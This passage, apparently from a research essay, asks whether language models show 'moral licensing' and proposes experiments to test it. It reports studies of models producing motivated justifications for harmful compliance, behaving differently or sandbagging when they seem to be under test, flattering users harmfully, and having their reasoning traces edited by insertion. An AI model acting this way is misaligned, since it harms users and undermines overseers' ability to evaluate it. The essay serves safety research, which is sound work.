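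Disclaimers are the better test. Pasch found that an ethical disclaimer lowered an answer's chance of winning by 5 points with GPT-4o and 11 points with Llama, after adjusting for length and for how closely the answer matched its prompt. This counts against the invented example. However, answers with disclaimers may also have been vaguer or less complete, whereas the apology test held the content fixed. A warning could easily gain marks for safety and lose them for quality. Its effect on training would then depend on how the developer weighted the two.

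Reward models also differ from one another. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), two ranked full compliance with harmful queries first regardless of the user's motive, while others ranked it lower. Many ranked partial compliance last, although users liked it best.

There is one hint that a preference for cautious wording can lead a reward model to prefer harmful answers. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes a comparison model whose preferred training answers were longer and contained more hedging, meaning words that soften a claim. After this training, the correlation between the model's preferences and hedging rose from 0.07 to 0.26, and a 9.5% preference for harmful answers remained. Hedging may explain that preference, because the harmful answers in the test contained more of it on average, but a correlation of 0.26 is weak and the experiment didn't test this explanation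 directly.

Ethical language can lower a model's score when the judge stands in for a user who wants approval. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 models to please simulated users, half of whom were open to manipulation or wanted their existing views confirmed. In one published exchange, a 23-year-old aspiring model asks whether to take up smoking to stay thin, and the reply calls the idea "really smart and empowered".

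The judge in this study predicted how satisfied each user would be. Cautionary phrases and plain refusals were associated with lower scores in all three settings, as were suggestions to see a professional in the two settings about personal advice. Asking the user a question was associated with higher scores in those two settings, so a model could also improve its score harmlessly. Training a model to score well with a judge like this would tend to remove warnings. Whether training rewards ethical language therefore depends on the judge, and developers rarely publish enough about theirs for outsiders to tell.

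### Justifications that nobody rewarded

A model can also learn to write ethical-sounding excuses when no score depends on them. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) trained Llama 3 8B to behave one way, then told it to follow principles that required the opposite. They did this in five settings, four of which have little to do with safety.

| Setting | What training rewarded | What the later principles asked for |
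|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Complying with harmful requests | Avoiding harm |
| Risky | Recommending the safe option | Recommending the risky option |
| Safe | Recommending the risky option | Recommending the safe option |
| Now | Recommending a larger, later payoff | Recommending the immediate payoff |
| Later | Recommending the immediate payoff | Recommending a larger, later payoff |

For each training prompt, the model wrote 16 responses. The researchers kept the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones and trained the model to prefer the highest-scoring ones. They repeated this process ten times. In the HarmBench setting, which used 300 harmful requests, another copy of Llama scored how fully each response complied. In the other settings, a response earned one point if it made the rewarded recommendation and none otherwise. The only other part of the score was a penalty for putting the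 reasoning or the answer in the wrong format.

After each round, the researchers gave the model about 60 new prompts along with the opposing principles, which it had to reason through in its trace. As training went on, it followed the principles less and its traces contained more motivated reasoning. In one trace, the model justified writing a racist essay by claiming it would make people angry, raise awareness and so help combat racism. Similar excuses appeared in the harmless settings. A model that had learned to choose quick payoffs dismissed a later one with "I may not even need it in a year".

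Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rated each trace from 1 (fully genuine reasoning) to 5 (fully motivated reasoning). To check these ratings, one of the researchers rated 50 traces from the Later setting. The two scores matched exactly in 27 cases and were within one point of each other in 46. With the scale reduced to two categories, Cohen's kappa was 0.80, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is good agreement, but the traces were about payoffs, so it is only weak evidence of how well Gemini judged reasoning about harmful requests.

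These experiments rewarded conduct, and no response scored higher because its reasoning trace sounded principled. Ethical justifications still became more common. A trained tendency and an instruction to reason about conflicting principles were enough to produce them. This makes rewards for sounding ethical less necessary as an explanation, because a model may write as though it were excusing its conduct even if no judge has ever favoured that style.

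It also gives a reason to doubt that licensing explains similar traces elsewhere. Training had already made the model likely to comply before it wrote anything about the principles. The justifications could still have made compliance even more likely, as excuses seemed to do in the self-jailbreaking experiments. Howe and Carroll did not replace the justifications with neutral text, so their results can't rule this out.

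The study is also limited because it used one small model, ran each experiment once and reports no error bars. The training data rewarded the opposing behaviour every time, which no developer would do deliberately. In the four settings about preferences, the prompt asked the model to name the answer it thought correct before considering the principles, which invites justification after the fact. When Howe and Carroll instead told the model to follow the principles, it did so more often. Motivated reasoning still usually increased over training, but less smoothly.

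Small automated reviewers approved some of the answers only when they also saw the justification, so a judge that scored reasoning traces might reward excuses.

### Training on answers can change the trace

Howe and Carroll's model changed how it reasoned even though the rewards put no direct pressure on the content of its reasoning. One possible reason is that the same parameters produce the trace and the answer, so a habit that training strengthens in one can spill over into the other. For example, a model that learns to put warnings in its replies may start to write them in its traces too.

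The other route is the way reinforcement learning assigns credit. It usually makes every token of a high-scoring response more likely, including tokens in the trace, even if the judge saw only the final answer. Suppose that traces mentioning stalkers are followed by replies with a line about consent more often than other traces are. In the invented example, those replies score 7, so the remark about stalkers also becomes more common, although no judge read it. That could happen whether or not the remark helped to produce the reply. Scores that depend only on the result are usually called outcome rewards. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) reports that they don't ensure that the reasoning contributes to the answer.

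Some developers nevertheless prefer to leave traces unscored. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* describes the trace as a private space where training does not punish the model for what it writes. The worry is that punishment would change the model's wording without changing its conduct. If a model lost points for writing "this would help a stalker, but I'll explain it anyway", it could most easily improve its score by dropping the sentence and keeping the explanation. Rewarding expressions of concern would create the reverse problem, because the model could add them without behaving any differently.

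An unscored trace is therefore somewhat better evidence about a model's reasoning than a scored one, but readers can't easily be sure which kind they have. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic mistakenly exposed Claude Mythos Preview's traces to its training signal in about 8% of training episodes, in at least the second such incident. Other methods shape ethical reasoning on purpose. In deliberative alignment, for instance, a judge selects the example traces.

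### Do models behave differently when they seem to be under test?

In people, licensing appears mainly when somebody is watching. The reward explanation also involves an audience, the judge that scores the model's outputs during training. Once a model has learned that warnings are rewarded, it may keep writing them for users who ignore them and in reasoning traces that nobody reads. A more flexible model might learn to recognise when a judge is likely to be reading and behave differently then. Several recent studies have looked for this difference.

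*When Do Language Models Cross the Line?* (2026) reports a result that fits the idea of appearing ethical especially well. Telling models that they were being evaluated shifted three behaviours in the direction that looks safer. The models distorted information less and took risky actions less often, and they became slightly more likely to underperform on purpose, which looks cautious but means not doing what the task required. However, if the models were adjusting to the chance of being caught, mentioning a specific check on the truth of their answers should also have had a consistent effect, and it did not.

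In *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) found patterns inside reasoning models that accompanied remarks such as "the user might be testing my compliance", and edited the models' parameters to strengthen or weaken those patterns. They then gave the models 150 harmful tasks, such as forging a university transcript, in two versions. One version named a real institution and the other an obviously invented one, such as "Test University". The table shows how often each model carried out the tasks.

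| Model | Institution | Unedited | Less test awareness | More test awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | Real | 36.2% | 28.8% | 56.3% |
| QwQ-32B | Invented | 69.7% | 53.0% | 85.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | Real | 20.1% | 41.8% | 22.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | Invented | 37.5% | 68.0% | 42.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Real | 12.0% | 9.4% | 27.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Invented | 20.8% | 15.4% | 40.2% |

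Strengthening test awareness increased harmful compliance by 15 to 20 points in QwQ and the DeepSeek model, perhaps because a test seems to have no victims. If models simply behaved better under observation, compliance should have fallen. Qwen3 complied about twice as often when its test awareness was weakened, as expected, but strengthening it didn't make the model any safer. Both edits might have disturbed Qwen3's refusals in some more general way, and an edit of the same size in an unrelated direction would help to check this. On two other sets of harmful requests, Abdelnabi and Salem found no significant changes in compliance.

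In one of their examples, they asked the unedited Qwen3 for a fake product endorsement by the actor Dwayne Johnson. In its trace, the model treated the request as hypothetical and planned, "to avoid any issues", to note that the endorsement was fictional. It then wrote a usable endorsement with a postscript calling it educational. The phrase about avoiding issues suggests concern with how the answer would look, which a reward for disclaimers might have taught. It could equally be a stock phrase from the training examples.

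Compliance seems to depend more on what kind of test a model mentions than on whether it mentions one. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* distinguished remarks that the user was testing the model's ability to follow instructions from remarks that the user was testing its boundaries. Qwen3-32B complied 24 to 46 points more often after the first kind. This gap could reflect differences between the requests, so the researchers also inserted such remarks into traces that had not mentioned a test. Ten of the 11 inserted passages moved compliance in the predicted direction.

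This is close to the method needed to test licensing, and it shows that a sentence about why the user is asking can change what the model does. The sentence about boundaries raises the subject of safety, though it is not ethical deliberation, and the model complied less when it was present.

The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment on a more capable model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic suppressed internal features of the model that were associated with tests and fakery. With some of these features suppressed, the model talked less about being tested and misbehaved more. One would expect this if the model had behaved better because it recognised the tests. But one of the features concerned "fake or suspicious content", so suppressing it might also have made the model worse at noticing real wrongdoing.

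A model's words are an unreliable guide to whether it has recognised a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six open-weight models. Given a random test prompt and a random ordinary prompt, a simple classifier applied to each model's internal state identified the test prompt more than 70% of the time. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses to an honesty test gave no sign that the model had recognised it. Responses to the prompts that the classifier rated most test-like were barely more likely to show recognition.

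Models can also keep behaving differently on tests after mentions of testing are removed from their reasoning. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to add more type hints (labels for the kind of data a program handles) when a coding task looked like a test, then rewrote the reasoning traces until a detector found no mention of testing. The difference in type hints between test and ordinary tasks remained, at 7 percentage points in one model and 65 in another.

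None of this is evidence of licensing yet, because these studies compare a model that seems to be under test with one that doesn't. A model might comply with 10% of harmful requests when it seems to be under test and 20% otherwise, whether it first wrote an ethical paragraph or a neutral one. Its behavior would then depend on whether it seemed to be under test, but the licensing effect would be zero in both situations. In the human studies, people who had been watched doing a good deed behaved worse than people who had been watched but had done nothing good. The equivalent in a model would be an ethical paragraph that raises harmful compliance more in conversations that look like tests than in those that don't.

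## What experiment would tell licensing from the other explanations?

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have varied a model's own ethical deliberation and then measured whether the model complied with an unrelated harmful request. The request should be unrelated so that the arguments in the deliberation can't explain a change in compliance. If writing a paragraph about returning a lost wallet made a model more likely to help someone spy on a partner, the cause would have to be something other than the paragraph's arguments.

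The closest studies each lack part of this experiment. La Cava and Tagarelli used a character's good deeds instead of the model's own deliberation. Lehr and colleagues had GPT-4o write an essay and then announced an "unrelated task", but the task was to rate the man most of the essays were about. Macar and colleagues inserted ethical sentences into reasoning traces, but the sentences were meant to discourage blackmail the model was already considering. An experiment that combined their methods could test licensing directly.

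### Four kinds of passage

In the basic version, a model writes or receives a passage of about a hundred words and then gets a request it should refuse. Each trial is a new conversation, and the researchers pair every request with each kind of passage so that differences between requests can't explain the results.

| Passage | Example of its subject | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated ethics | Whether to return a lost wallet | Tests for licensing without giving reasons to refuse |
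| Ethics of the request | The harm of reading a partner's messages | Resembles what models usually write |
| Neutral deliberation | Which of two walking routes to take | Provides the baseline |
| Another author's ethics | The lost wallet, under somebody else's name | Tests whether the deliberation has to be the model's own |

The neutral passage also weighs two options, so the comparison separates the effect of moral content from that of deliberation in general. The passage about the ethics of the request needs its own baseline on the same subject, such as a description of how phones differ in size and price. That description must not start to solve the user's problem, because openings that did so in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* led to far more compliance.

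Neutral text can itself change how a model behaves. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) found several cases where morally irrelevant context led models to behave immorally. Meaningless filler can also affect behavior. In *Emergent Inference-Time Semantic Contamination via In-Context Priming* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 was given examples made of nonsense strings before a task about a dinner party. In about 40% of its responses, it abandoned the task and wrote more nonsense. The baseline should therefore be ordinary prose on many different topics.

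An inserted passage can also change how long the model keeps reasoning. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) reports that adding random text or characters often made the rest of the trace more than 50% longer. If neutral passages lengthened the reasoning more than ethical ones did, the difference in length could itself affect compliance, so the researchers should record how much the model writes after each passage.

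Moral passages can also affect later tasks that seem unrelated. In *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change*, simulated participants reflected on their personal values. In people, this should reduce the need to change an attitude to justify one's behaviour, but the simulated participants changed their attitudes more. The reflection had brought up other moral views, such as scepticism about consumerism, which then affected how they rated household items. A passage about a wallet might likewise bring up honesty in general. It would help detect this if the experiment used many moral topics and had people rate in advance how closely each relates to each request.

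Licensing is supposed to depend on one's own good deeds, so some of the unrelated passages should also describe the model's own conduct, for example by having it decide to return the wallet.

### Does the model have to write the passage?

If a researcher pastes in exactly what the model would have written, in the same place and format, the model continues as if it had written the passage itself. So any difference in how it continues after self-written and inserted passages must come from the wording, from how well the passage fits its surroundings, or from traces of the pasting.

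Macar and colleagues' results suggest that a sentence's effect on blackmail depends heavily on how well it fits the point in the trace where it appears. Sentences from the same model's reasoning in other runs had about as little effect as handwritten ones, while sentences the model produced at that exact point had a larger effect.

For passages about the request, researchers could restart the model many times from the same point and keep the paragraphs that turn out ethical or neutral. Someone who doesn't know the outcomes would have to remove any paragraphs that already contain a decision. This method won't work for unrelated passages, because a model asked about a phone will rarely start discussing a wallet. Researchers could instead ask the model to write the unrelated passage as an earlier task in the conversation, as Lehr and colleagues did with their essays.

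Each way of delivering a passage also needs its own neutral control, because the delivery itself may affect the model's answers. In Lehr and colleagues' second experiment, GPT-4o rated Vladimir Putin slightly higher when the prompt had offered a choice of essay, even when the essay it wrote was about statistics.

Models can sometimes detect inserted text. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked models about harmless preferences, such as indie games or blockbusters. They kept the questions that a model answered the same way across seven rewordings, then inserted text in the model's voice that argued for one of the options. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9% to 35% of the insertions that opposed its preference, depending on where they appeared, and it never identified its own text as inserted.

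A model can also resist inserted text without identifying it as inserted. When text inserted into its reasoning opposed its preference, Claude Opus 4.5 moved away from the inserted position 48.6% of the time. Across eight models, the odds of resistance were 6.5 to 32.4 times higher for text that opposed the model's preference than for text that agreed with it.

Inserting a paragraph into a model's deliberation could produce a false licensing effect. Many models would write a paragraph about the harm of spying anyway, so they may continue from an inserted one as usual. A neutral paragraph about phone sizes may look out of place and make the model more likely to refuse. The ethical paragraph would then seem to have raised compliance, even though the difference came from the neutral one.

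To check for this, researchers could ask the model after each run whether it wrote the passage, and compare the answers between conditions. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026), which studies how models recognise and react to their own text, warned models beforehand that the start of their response had a 50% chance of being pre-written. A licensing experiment should ask only afterwards, because a warning could change how the model treats the passage.

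Researchers should also inspect the raw text that the model receives. Wang and colleagues found that their testing software had added hidden tags to some messages from GPT-5.2, and Claude Opus 4.5 used the tags as a clue. Some companies don't let users insert text into a model's hidden reasoning, so it is easier to start with open-weight models.

### Giving somebody else the credit

The condition with another author tests whether the effect depends on the passage being the model's own. In Cummins and colleagues' experiments, even essays supplied by the user shifted GPT-4o's ratings, although Lehr and colleagues dispute that evidence. If a passage about a wallet increased compliance with harmful requests just as much under a stranger's name, moral licensing would be a poor explanation, because the model would have done nothing to earn a licence.

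The other author should be an unnamed person, not another AI. Xiao and colleagues mention evidence that people can feel licensed by their own group's good behaviour. If models showed anything similar, crediting the passage to another AI could preserve part of the licensing effect.

The wording of the label must also match across conditions, because much of the effect that Wang and Koch found depended on the word "your". That effect was much smaller in newer models, so a current model may show little difference between authors even if the passage itself has an effect.

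### What to measure

The main outcome should be whether the model gives substantive harmful help, because Ferguson and colleagues found that good deeds reliably led to licensing only in studies that measured bad behaviour. Established benchmarks such as HarmBench and StrongREJECT supply requests and scoring methods. The StrongREJECT grader combines a judgement of whether the model refused with scores for how specific and convincing the answer is. Its input is only the request and the final answer, so scoring is blind to which passage was in the trace.

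A visible warning could still mislead the grader. Most of the judge models that Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested rated the same content as safer when it opened with an apology. If ethical passages led to more warnings and the grader rated answers with warnings as safer, it would undercount the harmful answers and could hide a licensing effect. Researchers could remove warnings and apologies before grading, then have people check a sample.

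The experiment also needs requests that the model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers. If a model refuses a request every time, the experiment can't detect a passage that makes refusal more likely, and it will probably miss a small effect in the other direction. Researchers could run each request several times with no passage, keep the requests with mixed results, and leave those preliminary runs out of the analysis. They should include both clearly harmful requests and ones that could be innocent, since theories of licensing in humans predict more of it when an act is ambiguous.

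Harmless requests that sound dangerous show whether the model has become more willing to answer in general. Suppose that deliberating about an unrelated ethical question raises the share of harmful requests the model answers from 20% to 23%, and the share of harmless requests it answers from 80% to 83%. The odds of an answer have risen by about a fifth in both cases, so the model has probably just become more willing to answer. If the share for harmless requests had stayed at 80%, licensing would be a better explanation.

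The experiment should also measure how harmful the model considers each request, to distinguish credentials from credits. Researchers could copy the conversation just before the model answers and ask for a rating in the copy, so that the rating can't affect the answer.

Excuses in the trace are a useful secondary measure. Kakkar and colleagues label reinterpreting who is asking and recasting the task as harmless separately. If compliance rose only in runs where the model wrote such excuses after the passage, the excuses would be a likely link between the passage and compliance. As with warnings, raters should read only as far as the sentence they are judging.

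### What each explanation predicts

The table gives the predicted change in harmful compliance compared with compliance after a neutral passage of the same length. The last column instead gives the change in how harmful the model considers the request after writing its own ethical passage. Loss of focus is the possibility that any long text makes a model worse at applying its safety training.

| Explanation | Unrelated ethics | Another author's unrelated ethics | Ethics of the request | Rated harm |
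|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing by credits | Up | No change | Up, except on flagrant requests | No change |
| Licensing by credentials | Little change | No change | Up on ambiguous requests | Lower |
| Moral consistency | Down | Smaller fall or none | Down | Same or higher |
| Learned format | No change | No change | No change | No change |
| Learned pairing of warnings and answers | Little change | Little change | Up | No change |
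| Reward for appearing ethical | Little change | Little change | Up | No change |
| Loss of focus in long text | No change | No change | No change | No change |

These predictions are firmer for some explanations than for others. The prediction that credits and credentials will give different results after unrelated ethical deliberation rests on Merritt and colleagues' suggestion that credits work across areas of conduct and credentials mostly within one. Xiao and colleagues tested the claim about credentials by giving some participants evidence that they weren't racist before a question about sexism, and others evidence that they weren't sexist before a question about racism. They found no sign that a credential from another area worked less well, but credentials from the same area hadn't produced licensing either, so there was little to compare.

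A passage about the ethics of the request also gives the model reasons to refuse, which could outweigh a licensing effect. The predictions for these passages leave that out, so the main test should use the unrelated passages.

Several explanations predict the same result in at least one condition. The next table shows what could separate them.

| Explanations | Shared prediction | Added condition or measure |
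|---|---|---|
| Credits and credentials | More compliance after the ethics of an ambiguous request | Ratings of harm |
| Credits and greater willingness to answer | More compliance after unrelated ethics | Harmless requests |
| Credentials and learned pairing | More compliance after the ethics of the request | A stock warning about a different danger |
| Learned pairing and reward for appearance | More compliance after the ethics of the request | Retrained copies of one model |
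| Learned format and loss of focus | No difference between ethical and neutral passages | No passage, and neutral passages of several lengths |
| Consistency and ordinary reasons to refuse | Less compliance after the ethics of the request | Unrelated ethics |

Putting an unrelated stock warning before a request separates credentials from a learned habit of answering after warnings. A warning about bleach doesn't show that the model respects privacy, so it should give no credential for a privacy-sensitive request about a phone, but it could still trigger the habit.

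If loss of focus is the cause, compliance should be lowest with no neutral passage, higher after a short one, and highest after a long one. If the ethical sentences are only a learned format, the length of a neutral passage needn't matter. Both explanations could be true, since one concerns ethical text and the other concerns text of any kind.

Merritt and colleagues also proposed checking whether credits run out, but this is harder with a model because each answer stays in the conversation and may influence the next. Wang and Koch found that after adopting a planted answer, GPT-4o kept it 26% of the time and Qwen 2.5 kept it 86% of the time, even when given an argument for their original view. A model that had complied once might therefore keep complying after its credit ran out. An experiment could avoid this problem by varying the number of ethical passages before a single request, as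 La Cava and Tagarelli did with good deeds.

### Retraining copies of one model

No passage can show whether a model learned a pairing from examples or through rewards, since either would leave it with the same habit. Researchers would need to control the training to find out. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) offers a useful method, which divides example refusals into a stock statement, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and a rationale that explains the danger. It then builds training sets from different parts, including rationales that name the requested action and rationales that refer only to "such a request".

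A similar study could start with one small model and train four copies on harmless instructions for risky jobs, such as felling a tree.

| Copy | Training |
|---|---|
| Warning first | Imitates answers that begin with a warning |
| Warning last | Imitates the same answers with the warning moved to the end |
| Warning rewarded | Learns from a judge that gives points for warnings |
| Warning ignored | Learns from a judge that gives no points for warnings |

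If ethical passages raised harmful compliance in the "warning first" copy but not in the "warning last" copy, that would show that imitation could produce the effect. A difference between the copies that learned from judges would show that rewards could produce it too. None of the copies would need harmful training material. The results would show only what each kind of training can do. To learn which kind shaped an existing model, its developer would have to repeat part of the real training with the examples or the judge changed.

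### How many requests?

Suppose a model complies with 20% of harmful requests after a neutral passage and 23% after an ethical one. By the usual conversion, this difference is about d = 0.10, close to the average that Ferguson and colleagues found in people. The standard formula for the number of trials in each condition is:

**n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²**

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two compliance rates. The 1.96 limits false positives to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. The first bracket squared is about 7.85, the second bracket is 0.16 + 0.177 = 0.337, and the squared difference is 0.0009, so each condition needs about 2,940 independent trials.

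That covers one comparison. If the researchers gave equal weight to all three ethical passages and tightened the threshold to allow for three tests, they would need about 3,900 trials per condition. To show that a rise on harmful requests was larger than any change on harmless ones, they would need about 5,700 trials for each combination of passage and request type, assuming the rate for harmless requests stayed at 80%.

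Finding enough different requests is hard, though generating the answers is easy. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* combined five benchmarks and had fewer than 2,500 requests left after removing duplicates. A current model may refuse most of those every time.

Running 294 requests ten times each would not make up the number, because a model treats most requests much the same way on every run. The second answer to a request therefore adds little information, and the tenth adds even less. The intraclass correlation measures this similarity. It is 0 if answers to the same request are no more alike than answers to different ones, and 1 if they are always identical. With a correlation of 0.8, ten answers to the same request contain about as much information as 1.2 independent answers, so all 2,940 answers contain about as much as 360 independent ones.

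Sampling several answers after the same complete trace is even less useful, because in GPT-OSS-20B fixing the trace almost determined the answer. Each new run should therefore restart right after the inserted passage, so that the model writes new reasoning as well as a new answer.

Using the same requests in every condition reduces the number needed, because the comparison then depends only on requests whose outcome changes. Suppose that switching from the neutral to the ethical passage turns 6.5% of requests from refusal to compliance and 3.5% from compliance to refusal, a net change of three points. About 870 requests would be enough to detect that change. If 30% of outcomes changed for the same net effect, detecting it would take about 2,600 requests. A small pilot on separate requests could estimate how many outcomes change. Repeated runs also help by giving a steadier compliance rate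 for each request.

The experiment needs many passages of each kind, as well as many requests. Suppose that differences in wording alone make compliance vary with a standard deviation of four points among ethical passages, and the same among neutral ones. An experiment with one passage of each kind would typically find a gap of several points even if ethical content had no effect, and adding requests wouldn't reduce this error. With 200 passages of each kind, the error would have a standard deviation of only 0.4 points. La Cava and Tagarelli paired each set of past acts with three decisions and each decision with three sets. Pairing passages with requests in the same way would let researchers separate the effect of a passage from the effect of a request.

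### Settling the choices in advance

The gap that Blanken and colleagues found between published and unpublished human studies could be wider with models, because a researcher can try fifty wordings in an afternoon and report only the one that worked. Registering the hypotheses, main comparison and analysis before collecting data makes this selection visible.

In *Revisiting moral licensing*, Peer Community in Registered Reports gave Xiao and colleagues' plan a "Level 6" rating for control of bias, meaning that no part of the data would exist until reviewers had accepted the plan. Researchers using a public model can't prove that they haven't already tried the experiment, but they could commit to testing a model released after registration, or let an outsider draw the passages at random from a large pool.

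Hua (2026), in *Moral Decision-Making Without Self-Image*, registered studies of "moral wiggle room", in which people avoid learning whether a selfish choice will hurt someone else. The studies test whether this behaviour depends on a self-image that people have and algorithms lack. The registered outcomes include whether the decision-maker reveals the payoffs before choosing and whether it then takes the selfish option.

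*Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* shows the kind of adjustment that registration should prevent. When reflecting on values had the opposite of the expected effect, the researchers added clarifications to the scenarios until it had the effect the theory predicted. That was reasonable because they wanted simulations that reproduced human results. But the result of a licensing test would be meaningless if researchers adjusted the prompts until licensing appeared.

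A plan should also state what would count as evidence against licensing. With 2,940 independent trials per condition and no observed difference, the 95% interval would run from about −2 to +2 percentage points. That result would rule out the three-point effect and be worth publishing, whereas a null result from 200 requests would rule out very little.

Researchers would then need to repeat the experiment with other wordings and models. When Wang and Koch reworded their moral dilemmas, a model's preferred answer stayed the same across all three versions for only 50% to 75% of the dilemmas. *Spurious Prompts* (2026), which studies how prompts unrelated to a task can steer a model's answers, used separate questions to search for such prompts, validate them and measure their final effect. A licensing study that searched for effective passages would also need separate questions for each step.

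Models from one developer can also react very differently. The dinner-party experiment found a clear effect of the earlier text in Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none in Claude Haiku 4.5. Agreement between closely related models is weak confirmation. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* found that opening sentences had similar effects on two models that had learned from the same teacher model. Testing models from different developers, with different safety training, would be a better replication.

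Publishing every passage would make replication easier, but a passage that greatly increased harmful compliance could help people get around safety training. Researchers could publish the compliance rates and the method for generating the passages, but share the most effective wordings only with the models' developers and other teams that agree to repeat the test.
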